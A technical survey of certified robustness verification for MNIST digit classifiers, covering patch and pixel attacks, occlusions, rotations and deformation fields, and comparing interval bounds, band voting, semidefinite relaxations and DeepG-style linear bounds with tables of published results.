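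Patch defences without proofs have a poor record. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested a filter that dims areas where pixel values change sharply. On MNIST with 2 by 2 patches, the filtered network kept 90.0% accuracy under an attack that ignored the filter. An attack that took the filter into account reduced accuracy to 60.7%, below the 80.1% of a network with no defence.

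### Interval bounds for each patch position

Chiang and colleagues adapt interval bounds to patches. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch gets the range from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its exact value. These ranges describe exactly the images that the attacker can produce there, so any looseness in the bounds comes from propagating them through the network. The program repeats the calculation for every position and keeps the lowest margin for each wrong digit. If all these margins are positive, no patch of that size can change the answer.

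Like other interval bounds, these need a network trained for them. Training a small network on all 576 positions at every step took 8.4 hours of GPU time and gave a certified accuracy of 60.4%. Training on ten random positions took 0.3 hours and gave 49.6%. Using a helper network to predict the most harmful positions took 2.6 hours and gave 53.1%. Certification checks every position regardless of how the network was trained.

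The table gives Chiang and colleagues' main MNIST results, averaged over three networks. The accuracies under attack come from 400 digits.

| Patch | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 80.1% | none |
| 2 by 2 | Interval bounds | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| 5 by 5 | Ordinary | 98.5% | 3.3% | none |
| 5 by 5 | Interval bounds | 92.9% | 66.1% | 62.0% |

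For the larger patch, accuracy under attack was within about 4 points of the certified accuracy, so most of the remaining failures are real weaknesses of the trained networks that tighter bounds would not remove. Some may be unavoidable, since a 5 by 5 patch can erase the crossing of a small 8. For the smaller patch, training on patches clearly helps, since the L-infinity network of Jiang and colleagues had a certified accuracy of only 68.9% against 2 by 2 patches.

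*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) instead covers each region of the image in turn with a mask larger than the patch and classifies each masked image. Some masks hide the patch completely, so the attacker cannot influence the predictions for those images. With 5 by 5 patches on MNIST, certified accuracy was 64.2%, about 2 points higher than with interval bounds. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.4%, more than 6 points higher than with interval bounds.

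### Lines and other shapes with the same number of pixels

A certificate for a square patch also covers every shape that fits inside the square, such as a line of five pixels in a 5 by 5 patch. Longer lines need a separate certificate. Chiang and colleagues trained networks on square patches and certified them against other shapes with the same number of pixels, or slightly more for some rectangles.

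| Pixels | Square | Parallelogram | Diamond | Rectangle | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91.6% | 92.3% | 91.6% | not tested | 92.5% |
| 16 | 69.4% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 55.4% | 46.7% |
| 25 | 59.7% | 55.2% | 53.6% | 50.9% | 32.4% |

They describe the transfer as surprisingly good, with losses of no more than 5% in most cases on MNIST. The loss is that small in six of the eleven comparisons, but at 25 pixels only the parallelogram stays within 5 points of the square, and the line loses 27 points.

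The line is harder than the square even though a straight line 25 pixels long fits on the image in only 112 horizontal and 112 vertical positions, fewer than half as many as the square. But the line crosses the whole digit, and the network had never trained on lines. Training on lines directly should take less computation than training on squares, though Chiang and colleagues did not try it.

### Proofs for scattered pixels

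If the attacker can alter any k pixels, there are soon too many possible sets to check one by one as k grows. Chiang and colleagues avoid this by changing the first step of the interval calculation. For each unit in the first layer, they add up the k largest absolute weights, which is the most that k altered pixels can raise or lower the unit's input. The resulting bounds are pessimistic because they allow a different worst set of k pixels for each unit, while a real attacker must choose one set for the whole network.

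Training can offset much of that pessimism. A fully connected network trained on these bounds had a certified accuracy of 96.0% for one altered pixel, 90.8% for four and 86.8% for ten. The 90.8% for four pixels anywhere in the image is almost as high as the 91.5% for a 2 by 2 patch on a small network, even though the four-pixel attack includes every such patch. A convolutional network reached only 75.9% for four pixels. Its filters are small, so a few altered pixels can change much of a unit's input, and the bounds are computed as if this happened everywhere at once.

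Networks that were not trained for such bounds need a more careful search. With five altered pixels, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² sets to rule out. The verifier Calzone reduces this number with covering designs, which are collections of larger sets such that every small set lies inside at least one of them. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the network can be proved safe for each set when all three of its pixels can take any value, those three proofs cover all six pairs. In practice, Calzone uses much larger sets and splits any set for which the proof fails. Once a failing set is down to the number of pixels the attacker may alter, an exact solver decides the case. A successor, CoVerD, chooses the set sizes more flexibly.

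*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds another way to split the problem. Its verifier can start with the whole attack and add up the largest possible effects of individual pixels. If this bound is too loose, the verifier fixes the location of one altered pixel, computes a tighter bound for each possible location, and continues with a second pixel where necessary. It can also split sets with covering designs, as Calzone does. Before starting, it tests a sample of subproblems to estimate which method will be quicker.

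Deng and colleagues tested nine MNIST networks on 100 digits each. They first removed the cases in which a five-pixel attack was already known to fool the network, which left 637. FocusBranch verified 575 of these within the 30-minute limit for each case, compared with 341 for the strongest earlier method, a version of CoVerD with tighter bounds. When Fashion-MNIST clothing images were included, FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original.

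These percentages are not certified accuracies, because they leave out digits with known failures. For one convolutional network, however, robustness to five-pixel changes is known exactly. The network classified 94 of 100 digits correctly, attacks succeeded on 27 of those, and Deng and colleagues' verifier proved the other 67 safe. Across all nine networks, the verifier proved 90% of the cases without known failures at five pixels, but only 62% at six. By contrast, a patch verifier can let 25 neighbouring pixels vary freely and needs only 576 passes through the network.

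### Voting over narrow bands of the image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limit how much of the classifier's evidence a patch can affect. Their network classifies a digit from a narrow vertical band of pixels, with the rest of the image replaced by a "no value" code. It repeats this for bands starting at each of the 28 columns, wrapping around at the right edge. Each band adds a vote for every digit whose score passes a threshold, or no vote if none does, and the digit with the most votes is the final prediction.

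If the bands are s pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 of them. For a 5-wide patch and 2-wide bands, that is 6 of the 28. In each of these bands, the attacker can at most take a vote from the leading digit and give it to a rival, which reduces the lead by 2. A lead of more than 12 votes therefore guarantees that the patch cannot change the answer. For example, if 4 has 20 votes and 9 has 5, an attack can bring the count to 14 against 11, but 4 still wins. A lead of exactly 12 can end in a tie, which the program breaks in favour of the smaller digit.

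The program counts all 28 votes, so its guarantee is certain, unlike that of ordinary randomised smoothing. On 5,000 validation digits, counting every band instead of sampling raised certified accuracy from 16.32% to 22.20%. Letting bands abstain or vote for several digits raised it to 53.22%. Abstaining matters on MNIST because many bands are blank. The digits fit in a box 20 pixels wide, so at most 21 of the 28 bands contain ink, and the blank ones would otherwise have to vote for a digit.

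| Method, 5 by 5 patch on MNIST | Unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Chiang and colleagues) | 92.9% | 62.0% |
| Masks (*Minority Reports Defense*) | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| Vertical bands (Levine and Feizi) | 96.54% | 52.44% |

Band voting does worst on digits, but on the CIFAR-10 photographs it certified 57.58% of images, compared with 30.3% for interval bounds. Training it on MNIST took only about one hour of GPU time.

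The comparison on digits understates the strength of band voting, because the method's formula does not depend on the patch's height. The certificate for a 5 by 5 patch therefore holds for any change to five neighbouring columns, which contain 140 pixels and span a quarter of the digit's box. Levine and Feizi's 52.44% is also a lower bound on accuracy when an attacker overwrites a full-height bar up to five pixels wide.

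### Why the direction of a line matters

A vertical line one pixel wide and the full height of the image touches only two bands, so a lead of more than 4 votes is enough for a certificate. A horizontal line across the full width touches all 28 bands, so the lead would have to exceed 56 votes. There are only 28 votes in total, so no digit can receive a certificate.

Horizontal bands certify against horizontal lines but not vertical ones. Levine and Feizi found them slightly worse than vertical bands for 5 by 5 patches, with a certified accuracy of 45.32% on the validation digits. Combining both kinds of band in one vote would not help, because a horizontal line would touch 30 of the 56 bands, and certification would then require a lead of more than 60 votes when only 56 are cast.

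Square windows could handle lines in both directions. With 8 by 8 windows at all 784 positions, a full-width line touches 224 windows, so a lead of more than 448 votes would be enough to certify a digit. Levine and Feizi used such windows to certify 44.04% of validation digits against 5 by 5 patches, which requires a lead of more than 288 votes. They do not report how many digits had a lead of more than 448.

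*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) measured the effect of patch shape on CIFAR-10. Patches 24 pixels wide and 1 tall, or 12 wide and 2 tall, brought the certified accuracy of vertical bands close to 0%. Levine and Feizi's best setting for these photographs used bands 4 pixels wide. A 12-wide patch then touches 15 of the 32 bands, so by the formula the lead must exceed 30. The paper's own defence, BagCert, combines evidence from small regions of the image and had a certified accuracy of at least 40% for every patch shape with the same number of pixels.

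### Choosing the attacked block inside the verifier

The methods above either check every position or change how the classifier reaches its answer. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) verifies an existing network in a single calculation that includes the choice of position. The image is divided into separate blocks, and the attacker may change any k of them, each by an L2 size of at most ε. The verifier looks for the allowed change that most increases a chosen wrong digit's score relative to the true digit's. If the wrong digit's score still stays below the true digit's, no allowed change can make the classifier mistake the image for that digit.

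The hard part is the network's ReLU steps. A ReLU turns an input z into an output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables, which makes the search difficult. Nakagawa and colleagues use an existing technique, semidefinite relaxation, to deal with it:

1. They put the number 1, all the pixel values and all the unit values into one long vector v.
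2. They form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains every product of two entries. In terms of P, the ReLU conditions are linear.
3. They drop the requirement that P be the product of a single vector with itself, and keep only the weaker condition that P be positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀPu is never negative for any vector u.

The problem is now convex apart from the choice of blocks. It allows some values that no real network would produce, so it can overestimate the worst-case effect of a change but not underestimate it. Unlike interval bounds, it keeps some information about how units depend on each other.

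### Three larger sets that are easier to search

The yes-or-no choice of blocks still makes the search slow. Nakagawa and colleagues replace the exact set with one of three convex sets that contain it:

- The full-group set allows a change of size ε in every block.
- The L2 set limits the whole change to an L2 size of kε.
- The group-norm set, which they call Group-Lasso, limits the sum of the block sizes to kε.

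For one attacked block, the group-norm set is the smallest convex set that contains the exact set, if the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values are ignored. For example, when ε = 0.1, a change of size 0.06 in one block and 0.04 in another is a weighted average of two changes in the exact set, with 60% of the weight on a change of size 0.1 in the first block and 40% on a change of size 0.1 in the second. Any other change in the group-norm set can be split in the same way, with the remaining weight on the unaltered image if the sizes add to less than ε. A convex set that contains the exact set must contain all such averages, so it must contain the whole group-norm set.

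This fails when the attacker can choose several blocks. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the group-norm set allows a change of 0.2 in a single block, twice the attacker's actual limit. For a linear score whose two largest block weights have norms 5 and 3, the true worst drop is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8, but the group-norm set gives 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. Adding the full-group limit of ε on each block would remove the extra changes and give the smallest convex set again. Nakagawa and colleagues use the two limits separately. Their L2 set is also larger than necessary for several blocks, since k changes of size ε in separate blocks have a total L2 size of only √k·ε.

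### How tight the group norm is, and what it saves

Nakagawa and colleagues compared the three sets with the exact block choice on 50 MNIST digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, using a network with two layers of 10 units. The attacker could alter one four-pixel block by up to 0.1. On average, the group-norm set raised the worst-case score difference by 0.34%, the L2 set by 20.76% and the full-group set by 92.82%. All the results compared use the semidefinite relaxation, so these figures measure only the effect of enlarging the set of changes, not how far the relaxation is from the real network.

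All three sets took less than 3% of the time needed for the exact choice. On the largest network, which had two layers of 20 units, they took about 0.08 seconds, compared with 116 seconds for the exact choice.

Nakagawa and colleagues justify the method by saying that the computation needed to check positions separately grows exponentially with the number of positions. For one patch, it grows only linearly. Their timings suggest that separate checks would have worked well here. A 5 by 5 image has fewer than ten four-pixel blocks, and with the block fixed, each problem should take about as long as the group-norm one. Solving them all would give the exact answer in under a second instead of 116 seconds.

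A full MNIST image has 196 blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, few enough to check one by one. The number of cases becomes very large only if the attacker can choose several blocks at once. There are 19,110 ways to choose two blocks and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten. With that many cases, a single calculation that covers them all has a real advantage.

### The comparison with other verifiers

On full-size digits, Nakagawa and colleagues compared their method with three existing verifiers. One is an exact method based on mixed-integer programming (MILP), and the other two, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, use linear bounds. The smaller network had two layers of 20 units and the larger had three layers of 100. The attacker could alter one 2 by 2 block. The table shows how many of 100 test digits each method verified.

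| Network and limit ε | Full-group | L2 | Group norm | MILP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary, 0.02 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 77 | 79 |
| Smaller, PGD-trained, 0.10 | 70 | 70 | 91 | 70 | 2 | 47 |
| Larger, ordinary, 0.02 | 59 | 59 | 69 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Larger, PGD-trained, 0.30 | 21 | 69 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The main result is the 91% on the smaller PGD-trained network, compared with at most 70% for the existing methods. But the existing methods apparently had to rule out a different set of changes. Nakagawa and colleagues describe them as verifiers for L_p-norm balls, and their illustrations show these methods' changes spread over the whole image. If the existing methods used an L-infinity ball with the same ε, they had to rule out changes of up to ε in all 784 pixels at once, with an L2 size up to 28 times the limit on a single block. Such a ball contains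 every allowed block change, so a proof for the ball would also cover block changes, but failure to find one would be little evidence about the network's robustness to them.

The semidefinite method itself verified only 70% of digits on this network with the full-group and L2 sets. The 21-point gain therefore came from describing the attack more precisely, and other verifiers might improve in the same way. A fair test would run CROWN separately on each of the 196 blocks.

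On the larger ordinary network, MILP and CROWN verified 84% of digits and the group-norm method verified 69%. If the baselines were in fact tested against the larger set, they proved more digits safe against a stronger attacker. Nakagawa and colleagues respond that their method works especially well on digits that are hard to verify. The bottom row of the table supports this, but the 15-point deficit shows that the semidefinite bounds can also be looser.

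The attack in these tests is also much weaker than a real patch. A change of L2 size 0.1 spread evenly over four pixels alters each by 0.05, while overwriting them can produce an L2 size of 2. The blocks lie on a fixed grid, so the proofs do not cover a patch that straddles two blocks, and each proof rules out only one specified wrong digit. Chiang and colleagues' 91.6% for 2 by 2 patches covers complete overwriting, all 729 positions and all nine wrong digits. However, their method needs a network trained for that purpose, while Nakagawa and colleagues' method does not.

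With ten attacked blocks, the group norm no longer gives the smallest convex set, but it still verified the most digits on the smaller PGD-trained network, at 80% compared with 70% for the full-group set and 66% for the L2 set.

### Occlusions that can lie between pixels

An occlusion is a rectangle that covers part of the image. Trying every possible image no longer works if the rectangle can lie between pixels or its pixels can vary in brightness.

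Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, handle these cases by adding layers in front of the network. The inputs to the new layers are the rectangle's position and size, and their output is the occluded image. For a rectangle that starts at column a and is w columns wide, the layers calculate how much of column i it covers as

ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − w)).

A column's coverage is 1 if the rectangle fully covers it and 0 if it lies at least a full pixel outside the rectangle. For example, a rectangle one column wide at a = 1.5 gives 0.5 for both column 1 and column 2. The layers do the same for rows and combine the two results with ReLU(column + row − 1), so a pixel is fully covered only if both its row and its column are. The last added layer moves each pixel's value towards the rectangle's brightness in proportion to the pixel's coverage.

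The whole calculation is now one ReLU network, so Guo and colleagues can give it to Marabou, an existing exact verifier. To save time, they divide the possible positions into smaller ranges and check the most likely wrong digits first. On a medium-sized MNIST network with a 5 by 5 rectangle of fixed brightness, verification took 113 seconds on average. It took 803 seconds when the occlusion was written directly as logical constraints, and often reached the time limit.

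They also tested rectangles in which each pixel can change independently, up to a set limit. The table shows how many of 30 digits a network with 600 ReLU units classified robustly.

| Largest change per pixel | 2 by 2 rectangle | 5 by 5 rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.20 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.30 | 26 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 24 | 8 |

Guo and colleagues list every digit as either robust or not, although up to 7.3% of the individual checks for the larger rectangle timed out. One known failure is enough to show that a digit is not robust, but proving that it is robust requires every check to finish. If any of the unfinished checks were for digits listed as robust, the robustness of those digits has not been fully proven.

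### Shared and free brightness in binarised networks

Guo and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network against occlusion is NP-complete, even if all covered pixels have the same brightness. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Occlusions at whole-pixel positions with a fixed brightness are easy to check one by one, so the hardness cannot come from them.

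In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) studied networks whose units output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their input. They found that verification is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value, but takes polynomial time if all covered pixels share one unknown value c.

The proof for the hard case starts with a logical formula and builds a network that evaluates it. The first layer reads each pixel as true if it is bright and false if it is dark, and the later layers output +1 only if the formula is true. An occlusion that changes the network's answer then exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

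The occlusion in this proof covers the whole image, so the proof does not show that the problem is hard for a small patch. For a window of 25 pixels, the number of different patterns of first-layer outputs grows at most as the 25th power of the number of units. This limit is polynomial but useless in practice, because with 100 units it is already above 10²³.

If all pixels in the rectangle share one value c, the input to each first-layer unit is mc + q for some constants m and q, so the unit's output can change at most once as c increases. With 100 units, the layer's outputs can change at no more than 100 points, which divide the range of c into at most 101 intervals. Within an interval, the first layer's outputs stay the same, so all later outputs do too. The program can test each interval at each position of the rectangle. In a ReLU network, however, later layers can add new bends, whose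 number can grow exponentially with depth.

Goyal and Dutta's algorithm needs a small correction. It tests each breakpoint and one value below the lowest, assuming that a breakpoint always behaves like the interval above it. But a unit with input 1 − c outputs +1 at c = 1 and −1 just above it, so the algorithm could miss a failure in the interval above c = 1. Also testing a value inside every interval fixes this. With 100 first-layer units and a 5 by 5 rectangle, the corrected algorithm needs at most 201 tests at each of 576 positions, or about 116,000 runs of the network. Goyal and Dutta report no experiments, so the method's speed on real digit classifiers is unknown.

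### Limiting the number of altered rows

Hierarchical smoothing, which Scholten and colleagues proposed in 2023, might work better against horizontal lines than vertical bands do. It treats the input as a matrix, assumes limits on how many rows an attacker can alter and by how much, and adds noise to randomly selected rows. If each matrix row were a row of the image, a full-width line would alter only one matrix row.

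There appear to be no published tests of the method on digits. Its image experiments used colour photographs, with each matrix row holding the three colour values of one pixel. On grey digits, that arrangement would limit only the number of altered pixels and the total size of the change, whether or not those pixels form a line. Making each matrix row a whole image row would preserve the line's shape, but overwriting all 28 pixels in a row can change the image by up to 5.3 in L2 norm. For the certificate to cover such a change, the classifier would have to recognise digits under strong noise or with many rows hidden.

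## Proofs for digits whose ink is rotated, bent or moved

A patch leaves most of the digit unchanged, so a verifier can let the covered pixels vary freely and keep the rest fixed. A rotation changes pixels all over the digit, but the angle alone determines their new values, so proofs that treat those pixels as independent usually fail.

### Why intervals fail on a moving stroke

When the bar that is 2 pixels wide and 20 tall slides right by a distance t of up to one pixel, the bar's left pixel in each row falls to 1 − t and the pixel just right of the bar rises to t. Each of these 40 pixels takes every value from 0 to 1 as t varies, so interval bounds give each one that full range. The resulting box contains all the shifted bars, but it also contains a bar one pixel wide, a bar three pixels wide and about 10¹² black-and-white bars with ragged edges, almost none of which a shift can produce.

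Suppose the margin is 0.1 times the sum of those 40 pixels, minus 1. The two pixels in each row add up to 1 wherever the bar is, so the sum is 20 and the margin is 1. The intervals allow any sum from 0 to 40, so the margin computed from them ranges from −1 to 3, and the proof fails because that range includes negative values.

One way to repair it is to cut the range of t into pieces of width w and prove each piece separately. The lowest margin the intervals then allow is 1 − 2w, so the proof succeeds for any piece narrower than half a pixel. The other way is to record each pixel as a function of t. When the program adds 1 − t and t, the t cancels and the margin is exactly 1.

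Rotations cause the same problem. Ink 10 pixels from the centre moves about one pixel for every 6 degrees of rotation, which is enough to change a pixel on a sharp edge from blank to full ink. A range from −30 to 30 degrees moves that ink across more than 10 pixels.

### Linear bounds in the angle

As the angle θ changes, a pixel's value follows a curve, because interpolation blends different neighbours at different angles. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose this curve between two straight lines,

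aθ + b ≤ pixel value ≤ cθ + d,

for every angle in a piece of the range. Their system, DeepG, finds the lower line in three steps:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a sample of angles and uses linear programming to find the line that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
2. It bounds how far the true curve can dip below this line between the samples. If the gap between curve and line has a slope of at most L, then over an interval of width w it cannot fall more than Lw/2 below its value at the midpoint. The program keeps splitting the worst interval until the bound is tight enough.
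3. It lowers the line by that amount.

In one example, a pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.90θ, but it is too high at θ = 0, where it would put the pixel above full ink. DeepG calculates that the line is too high by at most 0.10, so 0.97 − 0.90θ never exceeds the pixel's value between 0 and 45 degrees. The upper line works the same way.

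An existing verifier, DeepPoly, then propagates linear bounds through the network. Because all pixels depend on the same θ, much of the change in their values can cancel out, as it did for the bar.

Using one pair of linear bounds for the whole transformation also avoids the looseness that accumulates when a program bounds each multiplication and interpolation separately. In a test by Balunović and colleagues with shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, separate linear bounds certified 14% of images, while DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once, certified 90%.

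### Certified rates on MNIST

Balunović and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of change, using data augmentation and PGD. The certified figures are percentages of the digits the network classified correctly in a sample of 100.

| Allowed change | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 99.1% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
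| Rotation up to 2°, shear and scaling up to 2%, slight change of contrast and brightness | 99.2% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Rotation up to 5°, scaling up to 5%, larger change of contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 0.0% | 34.0% |

An attack that tried 100 random transformations per digit succeeded on at most 1% of digits in every row. Most of the uncertified digits are therefore undecided, meaning they have neither a proof of robustness nor a known successful attack. Undecided digits make up about two-thirds of the sample in the last row.

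Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, later tested the same MNIST network against rotation with their system Super-DeepG. With the range of angles cut into pieces of 6 degrees, it certified 86 of 100 digits, the same as DeepG. With pieces of 1 degree, both systems certified 98, which is every digit the network classified correctly. The 12 additional digits were therefore also safe, but the 6-degree pieces were too wide for either system to prove it.

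DeepG needed 211 seconds per digit for the narrow pieces, and Super-DeepG needed 0.40. Super-DeepG is faster partly because it uses a formula in the first step to find the best line below the sampled values. That line must touch at least one sample, or it could be raised. Once the point of contact is fixed, the other samples limit the slope, and the formula gives the best slope. Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn as the point of contact, for all pixels at once, on a graphics processor. It also replaces the repeated splitting in the second step with a fixed set of equal intervals. Part of the 526-fold speedup comes from the change of hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

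*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the bounds in another way, by enclosing each pixel's curve with bent lines instead of straight ones. With 6-degree pieces, bent lines certified 91 digits, five more than straight lines, but took 28.3 seconds per digit compared with 1.14. For rotations of MNIST digits, narrower pieces were a better use of computing time than bent lines.

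Even intervals can work if the pieces are narrow and the network has been trained for them. The verifier FGV, from *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022), uses intervals that take very little computation. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, it certified 94.2% of 10,000 digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, using pieces of a quarter of a degree and taking 0.002 seconds per digit. Super-DeepG certified 94.3% on the same network with wider pieces of 2 degrees, but took 0.17 seconds per digit. On a CIFAR-10 network without this training, FGV levelled off at 23% however narrow the pieces were, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

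Each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces. Shifts of up to 1 pixel in each direction, in steps of 0.2, make 100 pieces, and Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 digits against these shifts in 1.34 seconds per digit. Pieces of 1 degree and 0.2 pixels would divide the full range of Engstrom and colleagues' grid attack into 54,000 pieces, which would take about 12 minutes per digit at the same pace, slow but possible. Neither Balunović and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues report such a test, so the accuracies of about 97% under the grid attack still have no matching proof.

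### Networks that make the proof easier

Balunović and colleagues also trained one MNIST network design in six ways and tested each version against shifts of up to 2 pixels. DiffAI is a training method that includes provable bounds in the loss.

| Training | Random attack succeeds | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Augmentation | 4.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% |
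| L-infinity PGD | 45.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| L-infinity DiffAI | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD and augmentation | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% |

Augmentation provides most of the robustness to shifts, cutting the attack's success rate from 52% to 4%. L-infinity PGD training alone barely lowers that rate. Adding it to augmentation lowers the attack's success rate by only 3 points but raises the certified rate by 30, because the gap between the lower and upper lines acts like a small independent change to each pixel, and PGD training makes the network tolerate such changes.

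### Transformations as extra layers

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, add the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier, much as OccRob does for occlusions. The combined network takes the transformation's parameters as input and keeps the digit fixed. A verifier built for norm balls can then search a small ball of parameters.

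Brightness and contrast show how this works. If contrast changes by c and brightness by b, a pixel x becomes v = (1 + c)x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLU units do the cutting:

new value = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

For v = 1.2 this gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and for v = −0.3 it gives 0. The verifier now has two inputs instead of 784, and the layers still change every pixel by the same rule.

Mohapatra and colleagues report certificates 100 to 1,000 times larger than those from converting the change into a pixel norm, and a further gain of 100% to 300% from splitting the parameter range. The first ratio is large in large part because the baseline is weak, since covering a one-pixel movement of a sharp edge requires an L-infinity ball of radius 1. The method also suits rotation less well than brightness, because rotation involves sines, cosines and products, and Cohen and colleagues point out that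 bounding each of these separately often gives a loose result.

Whole-pixel shifts don't need these methods. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 images, and classifying all of them is an exact proof for those shifts, but not for a shift of half a pixel. Testing separate angles leaves the same kind of gap. Mohapatra and colleagues note that an attacker who tries a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees and fails at both 30 and 30.00009 degrees might still succeed in between. DeepG closes these gaps with its limit on the slope.

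### Deformation fields with a smoothness limit

A deformation field can move each pixel differently, whereas a rotation turns them all by the same angle. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) gave the first robustness certificates for deformation fields. It limits each pixel's displacement to δ horizontally and vertically, and limits the difference between neighbouring pixels' displacements to γ in each direction.

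Without the smoothness limit γ, each pixel's reading position can vary independently. For grey images, the set of deformed images is then exactly a box, so intervals add no error at the input. The box is also easy to compute. Between four pixel centres, the interpolated value at (v, w) has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, which is linear in v for fixed w and linear in w for fixed v. The pixel grid divides a square neighbourhood into pieces, and the extremes must lie at the corners of these pieces. For a displacement of less than one pixel, there are only nine such points to check.

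But this set also includes changes that erase strokes instead of bending them. In a bar two pixels wide, every ink pixel has a blank neighbour. If δ = 1, each can take its value from that neighbour, and the whole bar disappears, which no classifier can be robust to. On a network trained with DiffAI, the share of digits that DeepPoly certified fell from 90% at δ = 0.3 to 1% at δ = 0.9, and part of that fall must be due to strokes vanishing.

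The smoothness limit rules out such changes, since the bar's two columns would have to read in opposite directions. To use it in a proof, Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel's value by a plane in its own two displacements, then add the limits on neighbouring displacements as further constraints. In their small example, the network is safe if

x₁ − x₀ − 0.125 > 0.

Displacements of up to half a pixel let x₀ range from 0 to 0.25 and x₁ from 0.25 to 0.75, so intervals give a lowest value of −0.125 and the proof fails. The planes bound x₁ from below by 0.5 + 0.5w and x₀ from above by 0.125 + 0.25v, where v and w are the horizontal displacements of the two pixels. On their own, the planes also give −0.125, at w = −0.5 and v = 0.5. If v and w may differ by at most 0.25, that combination is ruled out, the lowest value rises to 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

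The table gives the certified percentage of 100 MNIST digits for a small PGD-trained convolutional network. The exact solver had five minutes per digit.

| Displacement δ | Smoothness limit γ | DeepPoly | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 51% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.4 | none | 6% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 77% | 99% |
| 0.5 | none | 0% | 76% |
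| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35% | 89% |

Without a smoothness limit, DeepPoly certified 6% of images at δ = 0.4 and the exact solver certified 89%, so nearly all of DeepPoly's failures came from loose bounds inside the network. A smoother field helps DeepPoly most because less imprecision propagates through the layers.

The highest rates are for very restricted changes. With γ = 0.001, displacements at opposite corners of the image can differ by only about 0.05 pixels, so the whole digit shifts almost uniformly by a fraction of a pixel. The rows with γ = 0.1 allow real bending, and the exact solver certified 85% even at half a pixel. Half a pixel is still less movement than the ADef attack typically needed to fool ordinary networks.

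Ruoss and colleagues rightly advise using specialised methods such as DeepG for rotations. A displacement limit of half a pixel over the whole image allows a rotation of only about 2 degrees, because the corners move furthest. They also say that rotation breaks the smoothness limit near the centre of rotation, which seems to be a mistake. When the image turns by θ, the displacements of adjacent pixels differ by at most sin θ in either direction everywhere in the image, which is 0.09 pixels at 5 degrees.

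### Voting over random rotations

Randomised smoothing can add noise to a digit's angle instead of its pixels. The program rotates the digit by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes the majority vote. If an attacker has already rotated the digit, that only shifts the mean of the random angles, so the formula for pixel noise still applies, with the angle as the only variable. If the winning digit gets a share p of the votes, no rotation smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer. With σ = 10 degrees and 99% of the votes, this limit is about 23 degrees.

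This proof assumes that rotating an image by angle a and then by angle b gives the same result as rotating it once by a + b. On a pixel grid the results differ, because two rotations interpolate the image twice and a single rotation interpolates it once. Shifts are a simpler example of the same problem. Two half-pixel shifts turn a vertical line one pixel wide into columns of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, while a single one-pixel shift leaves it sharp. The difference has an L2 norm of 0.61 per row, or 2.7 for a line 20 pixels tall.

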